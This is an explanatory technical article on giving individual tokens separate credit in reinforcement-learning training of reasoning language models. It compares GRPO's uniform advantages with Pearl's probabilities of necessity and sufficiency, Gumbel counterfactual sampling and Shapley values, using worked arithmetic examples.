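# Rewarding individual tokens for being sufficient or necessary to a correct answer in language-model reasoning

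## Why give the tokens of one answer different amounts of credit?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result. In language-model training, the model writes a long piece of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm then has to encourage some of what the model wrote and discourage the rest. Several of the most popular algorithms give every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same credit. One alternative gives each token its own credit based on two causal tests, which are whether keeping the token raises the chance of a correct answer and whether altering it changes the answer.

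### One reward for thousands of tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the model computes fresh probabilities with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole response $o = (o_1, \dots, o_T)$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product:

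$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \pi_\theta(o_1 \mid q) \times \pi_\theta(o_2 \mid q, o_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(o_T \mid q, o_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $o_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. The policy here is the model being trained, and its actions are tokens.

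Models trained to reason write a reasoning trace before they give a final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the length of these traces as roughly 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Training usually assigns the whole trace a single outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. This reward is appealing because it is simple to compute. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a program can compare an answer with the answer key by an equality test, but that there is no obvious automatic way to give partial credit to a half-finished solution.

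A policy gradient uses the reward to change the model. The model first samples a rollout, which is one continuation up to a final answer. For each token in the rollout, the gradient gives the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable in its context. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the update is this direction multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. That number is usually an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. As *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents, explains, a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged.

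The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. With an outcome reward its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ the reward of the sampled response, and $b$ a baseline such as the model's average reward on the question. The difference $R - b$ plays the part of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so if every token the model might draw gets the same credit, the pushes cancel on average. (The same cancellation turns up again below, where it does more work.)

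Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024, gets its baseline from a group of responses to the same question. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\hat{\sigma}_R}$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one response were correct, it would get about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to learning. Full GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and often adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model,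 but neither uses the reward to distinguish between tokens.

### The same credit for filler, calculation and mistake

The formula for $\hat{A}_i$ does not depend on the token position $t$, so under an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

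Suppose a model is asked what a customer pays for 12 notebooks at $3 each, with $4 off the total. One of the four responses reads, "Let me work this out. 12 × 3 = 38. No, 12 × 3 = 36. 36 − 4 = 32." The answer is right, so the advantage is +1, which multiplies the gradient at the opening filler, the false product 38, the "No" and the correct 36 alike. Another response in the group computes 36 at the first attempt but subtracts incorrectly and answers 31. Its advantage of −1 multiplies the gradient at the correct multiplication too. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" and objected that a successful attempt reinforces every wrong turn along the way.

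Tokens that get equal credit can still change in probability by different amounts. If the model already gave a token a probability of 99.9 percent, the gradient there is close to zero and the probability barely changes, while the same advantage has a much larger effect on a token the model was unsure of. Filler that the model predicts with near certainty therefore contributes less to the update than its length suggests. But this effect depends on how certain the model was of a token, not on whether the token helped.

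### Right on average, noisy in any one update

On average, GRPO does not train models to make mistakes and then repair them, though it may seem to. The prefix value, $V$, helps explain why. A prefix is the question plus whatever part of the response the policy has written so far, and its value is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from there. Here are invented prefix values for the notebook trace.

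| Text the model has just added | Prefix value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (question only) | 0.5 | |
| Let me work this out. | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 × 3 = 38. | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| No, | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 12 × 3 = 36. | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 36 − 4 = 32. | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The changes add up to +0.5, the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. Pang and Wang (2026) prove in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that the changes always sum to the reward minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel, and that the change in prefix value at a token equals that token's advantage. Ideal credit would therefore be zero for the filler and negative for the false product. GRPO instead gives every token the total of 0.5 divided by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5.

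Now look at the false product across many samples instead of one. Its prefix value is 0.2, so only one in five traces that pass through it ends in a correct answer. If the model gets the question right half the time overall, the average advantage at "38" is 0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is the change of −0.3 divided by 0.5. The filler averages out at zero. Further along the trace the raw average also contains whatever earlier tokens gained or lost, but that part is the same for every token the model might write next, so it acts as a baseline and cancels. With $g_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability at position $t$, Pang and Wang's result is

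$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V(q))\, g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(q, o_{\le t}) - V(q, o_{<t}))\, g_t\big]$$

The left side is uniform credit and the right side is token-level credit. For large groups, GRPO's average gradient equals the token-level one times $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. This factor depends only on $p$ (it is 2 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 3.3 when $p$ is 0.9), so it changes how much a question counts but not how credit is divided among an answer's tokens. Smaller groups add an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. Lambert describes a close relative of GRPO whose gradient is exactly unbiased because it compares each response with the average of the other responses.

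The objection to uniform credit must therefore be about noise. Each update uses only a handful of responses, and in a trace of thousands of tokens, the exact prefix before a given token may occur only once in all of training. A filler token, which should get zero credit, might get +1 in one response and −1 after a similar prefix in a later one. These errors cancel only over many updates, and only to the extent that the network generalizes from one context to another. Mishra and colleagues attribute the noise to REINFORCE's use of a single sampled reward in place of the expected reward. Zhang estimates that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of actions that share the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as gradient wasted on uninformative tokens and a diluted signal at decisive ones.

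According to Lambert, accurate token-level advantages would in theory give the lowest variance of the standard choices, so a model could learn in the same direction from fewer samples. This is the best argument for finer credit, but it applies only when the credit estimates how much each token changes the value of the prefix. A rule that assigns credit differently, such as by how much the answer shifts when someone alters a token, changes the average gradient as well as its variance. Such a rule may still be good, but it has to be justified in another way.

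It is less clear how much the noise hurts in practice. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model learned to reason at length when trained with GRPO and right-or-wrong rewards. Zhang thinks uniform credit works reasonably well for a single reasoning trace and breaks down mainly for agents that act over dozens of turns. Pang and Wang's own experiments give mixed evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using only outcome rewards, to find inputs that make a small string-processing function produce a given output. On familiar problems, the model learned to derive the inputs step by step in 85 percent of cases, although nothing rewarded the steps. On three of four harder test sets, that share fell below half, and the model went back to guessing whole strings. When Pang and Wang added functions with only one solution to the training problems, the share of derivations on the hardest test set rose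 from 48 to 93 percent and accuracy rose from 5 to 22 percent, averaged over three runs. Choosing better training problems can evidently provide some of the benefits one might want from token-level credit.

In a more direct measurement, Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and found that the gradients from a group of responses varied along only about two directions, whether the group held two, four or eight. They suspect the cause is giving every token in a response the same credit, which lets each response push the model in only one direction. However, they did not test token-level credit for comparison, and the model still learned faster with larger groups.

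GRPO's credit is also less uniform than its formula suggests. Suppose two of the four responses open with the same twenty tokens, but one ends right and the other wrong. The shared tokens get a +1 and a −1 in identical contexts, which cancel, so only the tokens after the split are reinforced or discouraged. More generally, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that, assuming one update per batch, the net credit of a shared stretch depends on the mean reward of the responses that share it, which is a rough estimate of the prefix value. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one mathematics dataset, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses contained some shared opening. However, that count includes overlaps of a few words, and once a response differs from all the others, its remaining tokens still get the same advantage as each other.

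### Other ways to divide the credit

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to the end of July 2026, of which 56 propose a core method for assigning credit and 13 do related work. One family of methods trains a critic, a second network that predicts the prefix value at every token. The older algorithm PPO works this way, but the critic is another large model to hold in memory, and its predictions are hard to get right over thousands of tokens. Other methods estimate prefix values from fresh rollouts instead. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning, but *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) points out that they evaluate whether a step is correct, not whether it contributed causally to the answer. A model that scores steps can also miss obvious errors. Karpathy recalled a run in which a language model acting as judge gave full marks to solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".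 Entropy weighting gives more credit to tokens at which the policy spread its probability over many candidates. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes those probabilities anyway, but the candidates may be different wordings that make no difference to the answer.

Zhang concludes that critics and process reward models remain predictions until someone checks them against an actual continuation or intervention. An intervention is a deliberate change to a trace, such as deleting, masking or replacing a token, to see the effect. The causal approach relies on interventions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to models that handle images as well as text in *Hacking Hallucinations of MLLMs with Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. They used a sufficiency score for the first of the two causal questions and a necessity score for the second, terms that go back to Judea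 Pearl's work on causation. They argue that neither score is enough alone, because sufficiency may retain tokens that play no causal part, and necessity may miss tokens that are dispensable one at a time but essential together.

In the notebook trace, GRPO gave the false product 38 a credit of +1, though it would probably be judged neither sufficient nor necessary. Keeping it lowers the chance of a correct answer, and replacing it with 36 leaves the answer at 32.

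## What does it mean for a token to be sufficient or necessary?

The false product 38 clearly did not help the notebook answer. To say this precisely for any token, we need definitions, and the usual ones come from the study of blame. A court may have to decide whether a drug caused a patient's death. Pearl's 1999 paper *Probabilities of causation* separates two questions that people tend to conflate in such cases. The first is whether the patient would have died without the drug, and the second is whether the drug tends to produce deaths that would not otherwise occur. Pearl gives each question its own probability.

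To apply these to text, fix a prefix. Let $x$ mean that a certain token comes next, and $x'$ that a stated alternative takes its place. In either case the policy continues to a final answer, which is correct ($y$) or wrong ($y'$). A subscript marks what would happen under a given choice, so $y_x$ means that the answer would be correct with the token in place, and $y'_{x'}$ that it would be wrong with the alternative. The probability of necessity (PN), the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of both together (PNS) are then:

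$$\text{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad \text{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y') \qquad \text{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

PN concerns successes. Among traces that contain the token and end correctly, it is the share that would have ended wrongly with the alternative. PS concerns failures: among traces that contain the alternative and end wrongly, it is the share that the token would have put right. PNS covers all cases, and is the probability that the answer would be correct with the token and wrong with the alternative. (Yu and colleagues have built an algorithm on PNS that works on whole reasoning steps.)

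The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding a token would produce a correct answer in cases where both the token and the correct answer are missing. Pearl restricts PS to these cases because a token can produce a correct answer only where there wasn't one already. PS therefore differs from the probability of a correct answer after the token, which on an easy question is high for nearly every token, including filler.

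### A token that raises success from 0.5 to 0.8

Suppose the answer is correct with probability 0.8 if the token stays and 0.5 if the alternative replaces it. Both probabilities can be estimated by sampling rollouts from the policy. PNS is harder to estimate because it concerns the pair of outcomes, one with the token and one with the alternative, and each run produces only one of them.

The two rates still narrow it down. The cases that succeed with the token consist of those that succeed either way and those that succeed only with the token, so these two shares add up to 0.8. The cases that succeed either way and those that succeed only with the alternative add up to 0.5. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

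$$\text{PNS} = 0.3 + r$$

where $r$ is the share of cases in which the alternative succeeds and the token fails. PNS is therefore at least 0.3. It is at most 0.5, because the alternative fails only half the time. The general rule, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove cannot be tightened without further assumptions, is

$$\max\big(0,\; P(y_x) - P(y_{x'})\big) \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min\big(P(y_x),\; P(y'_{x'})\big)$$

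PN is PNS divided by the token's success rate (0.8 here), and PS is PNS divided by the alternative's failure rate (0.5 here). The table shows three ways to fill in the missing information.

| Assumption | Right either way | Right only with the token (PNS) | Right only with the alternative | Wrong either way | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alternative never rescues a failing trace | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
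| The two continuations are independent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The alternative rescues as often as the rates allow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |

The assumption in the top row is called monotonicity. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk never protects anyone from the disease. The assumption is plausible when the token is a correct number and the alternative is a wrong one, but much less so when the two are different wordings of the same thought, because the model continues slightly differently after each and may make a mistake in either continuation.

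The division also assumes what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, which means that whatever determines the choice of token must not also influence how the answer turns out. This holds at a fixed prefix because the software draws each token with fresh randomness. It fails if someone compares finished traces that contain "wait" with ones that don't. Hard questions may well lead to both more uses of "wait" and more wrong answers, which would make the word look harmful even if it helps.

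Without monotonicity, 0.375 is still a lower bound for PN. Tian and Pearl relate this bound to a rule that courts have often used, which holds a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. When the risk more than doubles, PN must exceed one half, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. A token that more than doubles the success rate meets the same threshold, but the token in the example multiplies it by only 1.6.

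The example also shows that sufficiency and necessity differ little when both are computed from the same two rates. A sufficiency score with the alternative as its baseline is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A necessity score is also 0.3 if it measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls when the alternative replaces the token. PN and PS only scale this difference differently, at least under monotonicity. A second score therefore adds information only if it differs from the first in some other way, such as in its baseline or in what happens to the text after the token.

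### Why success rates do not fix the counterfactual

Pearl uses a bet on a fair coin to show that success rates don't determine the probability of necessity (PN). A player calls heads and wins a dollar. The chance of winning is one half whatever the player calls. But because the player won, the coin must have landed heads, and calling tails would have lost, so PN is 1. Now suppose the bookie ignores the call and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. The success rates are the same, but PN is 0 because the player would have won with either call.

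Two sampling programs could differ in the same way. For simplicity, suppose a single random number $u$ between 0 and 1 determines whether the continuation reaches the correct answer. With the token in place, both programs give a correct answer when $u$ is below 0.8. With the alternative, one program gives a correct answer when $u$ is below 0.5, and the other when $u$ is 0.5 or more. Both programs have success rates of 0.8 with the token and 0.5 with the alternative, but PNS is 0.3 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a similar construction for choices among many categories and conclude that no data can show which mechanism is the true one.

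The obvious remedy is to put in the alternative, sample a new continuation and check whether the answer is still correct. This assumes that the two continuations are independent, which gives a PNS of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Under independence, PN equals the alternative's failure rate, however often the original token leads to a correct answer. A filler word that leaves the success rate at 0.5 either way would therefore get a PN of 0.5. So if a correct trace turns wrong after a token is altered and the rest resampled, that is weak evidence that the token was necessary, because at a success rate of 0.5, resampling without altering anything would also turn half of the correct traces wrong.

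Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, criticizes most work on reinforcement learning for overlooking this difference between an action's average effect and what would have happened in a particular case. When unmeasured factors affect the reward, Pearl does not accept that an agent that failed with an action that tends to prevent the reward would have succeeded with one that tends to bring it. He does accept this inference when the reward is a fixed function of the actions.

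The ambiguity goes away when the mechanism is known. González and Nori (2024) relied on this in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, which used PN and PS to test language models. In one of their problems, the cause is that a number between 1 and 400 is divisible by 3, and the effect is that it is divisible by 6, so every counterfactual can be worked out by arithmetic. PN is 1, because no number is divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3, and PS is 0.50, because about half of the numbers that are not divisible by 3 are even. González and Nori asked models plain questions and counterfactual questions, which began by supposing that a number was divisible by 3, and computed PN and PS from the replies. GPT-4's replies gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. GPT-3.5-turbo made almost no mistakes on the plain questions but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong.

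Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, object that a model can match the true PN and PS while misjudging many individual numbers, because the errors cancel in the average. They therefore checked the verdict on necessity or sufficiency case by case, and fine-tuned models on dialogues that pair a factual question with its counterfactual. The objection also applies to tokens, since an average PN over many traces may be wrong for any one of them. But in both studies the cause is a fact in the question. When the cause is a token and the effect is the model's own answer, no rule of arithmetic determines what the model would have written instead.

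### Sharing the luck between the two worlds

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, supply the missing rule by specifying how the software draws each token. At position $i$, it adds a random number $U_{i,t}$ to the log-probability of every token $t$ in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest total:

$$o_i = \arg\max_t \big\{\log \pi_\theta(t \mid q, o_{<i}) + U_{i,t}\big\}$$

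If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), this procedure chooses each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns it. All the randomness comes from the numbers $U$, so replacing a token and reusing the same $U$ at every later position produces a counterfactual trace with no further randomness. In one example, a model gives its favorite color as "blue. It is the color of the sea." After "blue" is replaced with "purple", the model generates a thank-you to the user for asking if it uses new random numbers, but "It is the color of lavender." if it reuses the original ones. The method adds almost no overhead, because the software need only store the state of its random number generator at each position.

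When the random numbers used to generate a text weren't saved, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, draw new ones from among those that would have produced the same text.

Gumbel sampling keeps the original outcome unless an intervention makes another outcome more likely relative to it. Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and draws A. If an intervention shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the counterfactual draw is also A. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability and prove that it implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. If a single draw decided whether the answer was right or wrong, Gumbel sampling would therefore give a PNS of 0.3 in the earlier example. But a real continuation takes hundreds or thousands of draws, and stability at each draw does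 not guarantee monotonicity for the final answer. PNS could then be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, and estimating it would require simulating many pairs of traces.

Sharing the luck therefore picks out one value, but only by assuming a particular sampling mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel choice by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions, and acknowledge that other mechanisms fit the same probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues note that stability can fail when the software samples only from the most likely tokens, which is common practice. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), the method also always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote, which biases the counterfactual toward the original wording. This bias works position by position, so if the altered trace runs one word longer, the stored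 luck presumably lines up with the wrong words from there on, and the two continuations become nearly independent again.

### Four kinds of token in one trace

A token can be sufficient, necessary, both or neither. In this example, a weak model that gets the notebook question right three times in ten has just written, "So 12 × 3 = 36. Remember the discount: 36 − 4 = 32." The success rates below are invented, and the PN and PS values assume monotonicity.

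| Token | Alternative | Success if kept | Success if replaced | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | Well | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 (first number) | 21 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| discount | units | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| − | + | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The token "So" is neither sufficient nor necessary. The number 12 is necessary but not sufficient. A trace that starts from 21 notebooks almost never reaches the correct answer, but even when a trace starts from 12, this model usually gets the later multiplication wrong. The reminder about the discount is sufficient but not necessary. The model subtracts the $4 in most traces without it, and the reminder would correct nine in ten of the traces where the model doesn't. The minus sign is both, because replacing it with a plus sign makes the model add the discount to the bill.

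A reward for necessity alone would give little to the reminder, and a reward for sufficiency alone would give little to the 12. Neither result is obviously wrong. PN and PS depend on both the token and the policy that continues from it. With a stronger model, the 12 would have a much higher PS in the same text, because the multiplication after it would usually succeed.

### The choice of alternative

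They also depend on which alternative the token is compared with. The definitions use one stated substitute, though a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the bounds to causes with more than two values, but someone still has to decide which comparison matters.

Suppose the token is the correct product, 36, and the success rate is 0.8. If the alternative is "thirty", the model goes on to write "thirty-six", so the success rate stays at 0.8 and PN is 0. If the alternative is "let", as in "let me see", the model has to do the calculation later, so the success rate drops to 0.6 and PN is 0.25. If the alternative is 38, the success rate drops to 0.1 and PN is 0.875.

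One can also draw the substitute token at random. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, lists three sources to draw from: all actions with equal probability, a fixed reference policy, or the current policy. It uses the current policy in training. With text, drawing every token with equal probability would mostly produce nonsense, and almost any token would look necessary by comparison. For the minus sign above, suppose the current policy writes "−" with probability 0.99 and "+" otherwise. A redraw then nearly always gives back the minus sign, and the average success rate after a redraw is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.9805. The minus sign raises the success rate by less than 0.01 compared with that average, but by 0.95 compared with the plus sign.

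The two figures are useful for different purposes. The small one is the token's advantage, the change in prefix value at that token, and it reflects how little the policy has left to learn there. The large one better indicates what the answer depends on.

### Tokens that repeat each other or need each other

Suppose a trace gives the subtotal twice: "The notebooks come to 36. That is 36 before the discount." Blanking out only one 36 leaves the answer at 32, because the model can read the number from the other place. If both are blanked out, the model can no longer get the answer. Each 36 therefore has a necessity of 0 when tested alone, although the model needs at least one of them. Pearl's example is a firing squad of two riflemen who never miss and who fire on the same signal. If one man had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed the prisoner, so each shot has a PN of 0 and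 a PS of 1.

A token can also be redundant because the model could have supplied the same information later, in text it never wrote. If it had not stated the product where it did, it might have worked it out on the next line. If the experimenter regenerates everything after the altered token and the model does this, the original 36 looks unnecessary even though the actual answer came from it.

Tokens that matter only together pose the opposite difficulty. If the tokenizer splits 36 into the digits 3 and 6, changing either one spoils the answer, so both are necessary, but how sufficient each one is depends on how often the other is present. Pearl's example is a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen. Striking a match has a probability of sufficiency close to 1 because oxygen is nearly always present, while oxygen's is close to 0 because people rarely strike matches.

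PS also depends on whether the partners tend to appear together. Suppose two separate fair coins decide whether there is oxygen and whether someone strikes a match. Forcing the match to be struck then produces a fire half the time, and its PS is 1/3. If one coin decides both, forcing the match still produces a fire half the time, but its PS drops to 0 because there is no oxygen whenever there is no fire. Tokens in a trace are often linked in this way because the model generates each one based on those before it.

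Testing tokens in groups would catch the redundancy that Guo and colleagues warned of, but it soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger. A trace of 500 tokens contains 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples, and even testing every triple could miss the redundancy if a model states the same fact four times.

### Actual causation and its price

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an "actual cause" that handles redundancy by testing necessity under changed circumstances. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the simple test of necessity does not count Suzy's throw as a cause. The original definition lets us assume that Billy does not throw, in which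 case the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. A further condition on sufficiency prevents Billy's throw from counting as a cause by the same argument.

Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. It allows the investigator to hold other facts fixed, but only as they actually were. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. Hold that fixed, take away Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives. (Philosophers call this kind of inquiry "token causality", but as Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, explain, the term refers to particular events and has nothing to do with pieces of text.)

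Halpern's version gives a reason to leave the later text of a trace unchanged when removing a token. The model did not recalculate the product later in the trace. With that held fixed, removing the 36 leaves the model without its subtotal, so the 36 counts as a cause. If the trace states the subtotal twice, removing one statement does not change the answer, because the other is still there. The cause is then the pair, and Halpern calls each statement part of a cause.

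These verdicts are all or nothing. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) compares an election won by 11 votes to 0 with one won by 6 to 5. Under the earlier definitions, every vote for the winner is a cause in both elections, although a single vote matters far more in the close one. Chockler and Halpern had proposed a degree of responsibility to capture this difference, equal to $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the vote decisive. Each vote for the winner gets 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide, where five others would have to switch first. By the same rule, if a trace states a fact $n$ times and any one statement is enough for the model, each statement gets $1/n$.

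The results also depend on how the investigator describes the situation. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that Billy's throw does count as a cause if the description records only who threw, not whose rock hit. Likewise, describing a trace as tokens may give different causes than describing it as steps. The definitions also treat all background randomness as fixed, so applying them to a model that samples its text requires something like the stored Gumbel numbers.

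The biggest drawback is the amount of computation required. Deciding whether something is a cause under the original definition is NP-complete when every variable has two values, so no efficient general method is known, and it is believed to be harder when variables have more values. Halpern's version is easier in theory, but a direct search still has to consider which other tokens to hold fixed. For one token in a trace of 500, there are $2^{499}$ choices, or about $10^{150}$.

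### Shapley values and their price

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are tokens, and $f(S)$ is the success rate when the trace keeps only the tokens in the set $S$. The Shapley value of token $t$ is the average amount it adds to the tokens already present, over all the orders in which one could put the $T$ tokens back:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \not\ni t} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{t\}) - f(S)\big]$$

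The token values add up to the difference in value between the full trace and the empty one, so the method neither loses credit nor counts it twice.

For a trace of two tokens $a$ and $b$, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\{a\}) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\{a,b\}) - f(\{b\})\big]$$

The left-hand bracket measures what $a$ achieves alone, a form of sufficiency, and the right-hand bracket measures what the full trace loses without $a$, a form of necessity. The Shapley value is their average.

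| Pair | Gain from one token alone | Loss if one token goes | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The answer needs both tokens | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Redundant tokens therefore now receive some credit. But the average hides the difference between the two pairs, which matters for shortening traces because one of two redundant tokens can be removed, while two tokens that the answer needs must both stay. Separate scores for sufficiency and necessity preserve this difference.

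An exact calculation needs the success rate for each of the $2^T$ subsets of tokens, and most subsets would be text with many missing tokens, unlike what the model normally reads. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling subsets at random, with an estimator that updates all $T$ values from one subset in time proportional to $T$. They also replace actions instead of deleting them, which would avoid gaps in the text. When the replaced actions lead back to a situation from the original run, their method reuses what happened there. Otherwise, it samples again. They report faster learning than earlier methods on two artificial tasks designed to make credit assignment hard.

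Text is a less favorable case because a language model conditions on the whole prefix, which never matches the original again once a token has changed. Everything after the first changed token is then sampled afresh, with the same weakness as independent resampling. Suppose a trace consists of a filler word with two equally likely wordings, followed by one token that is right half the time regardless of the filler. With the current policy as the baseline, the formula gives the filler a credit of 0.125 in a correct trace and −0.125 in a wrong one. These credits cancel on average, as they do under GRPO, but in any single trace the filler still gets credit or blame for a token it did not affect.

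## How can a token's own contribution be estimated?

The Shapley value averages a token's contribution over every order in which the tokens could be added to the trace. Practical methods use only the order in which the model wrote them, and measure what each token adds to the text before it. The most direct sufficiency score is the change in prefix value, which can be estimated by sampling rollouts from just before the token and from just after it, then subtracting the first success rate from the second. If 32 of 64 rollouts reach the correct answer from before the token and 48 of 64 do from after it, the score is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

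### Why the difference is the advantage

In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is $Q - V$, where $V$ is the value of the current situation and $Q$ is the average result of taking the action and then following the policy. In a board game with dice, one move can lead to several positions, so $Q$ has to average over them. The difference in value between one position and the next then mixes the quality of the move with the luck of the dice. Writing a token has no such luck in it. It always leads to exactly one new prefix, and no reward arrives before the final answer, so $Q$ is simply the value of the new prefix:

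$$A_t = Q(q, o_{<t}, o_t) - V(q, o_{<t}) = V(q, o_{\le t}) - V(q, o_{<t})$$

Pang and Wang could equate these differences with Shapley values because the differences along a trace sum to $R - V(q)$, so both methods divide a fixed total exactly. But they divide it differently. If a trace states the subtotal twice, the differences give nearly all the credit to the first mention, while the Shapley value would split it evenly.

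The value of a prefix is also the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A token with probability $p$ can therefore change the prefix value by at most $1 - p$. If the model was nearly certain to write a token, its score is close to zero even if the answer depends heavily on it. The minus sign in the discount example scored less than 0.01 for this reason.

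### Most of the text changes little

VinePPO, a training method from 2024, used these differences in place of PPO's critic. The software returns to an intermediate point in a response by feeding the partial text back to the model, samples rollouts from there and averages their rewards. This gives an unbiased estimate of the prefix value without a second network. VinePPO does this after each reasoning step, not after each token. Its developers found that PPO's critic often gave imprecise values and failed to separate promising steps from unproductive ones. They also found that most steps had little or no advantage over the step before. (A step with no advantage may still contain tokens whose effects cancel, such as a false product and its correction.)

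Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured how the success rate changes at each token. Seven models with up to 8 billion parameters each wrote one trace for each of 230 math problems. The researchers sampled 64 rollouts at every position, which took 4,047 GPU-hours. They called a token a cliff if the success rate dropped by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. Only 358 of the 1,610 traces contained one. To test whether cliffs matter, they drew new rollouts from wrong traces, starting just before and just after the first cliff. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems, a single new attempt succeeded 60 percent of the time without the cliff token and 23 percent with it.

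Some of these cliffs can't be real, however. Between 9 and 48 percent of them, depending on the model, were tokens that the model wrote with a probability above 0.99. Such a token can lower the prefix value by at most 0.01, but a drop had to reach about 0.18 to count as a cliff. Sampling noise is a more likely explanation than the one Ko and colleagues give. At a success rate of 0.5, a token that makes no difference would pass the test by chance about once in 360 positions, and a trace can have hundreds of positions. Ko and colleagues interpret these tokens as errors that the model makes with near certainty, but the prefix before such an error would already have a low value, so writing the error would change little.

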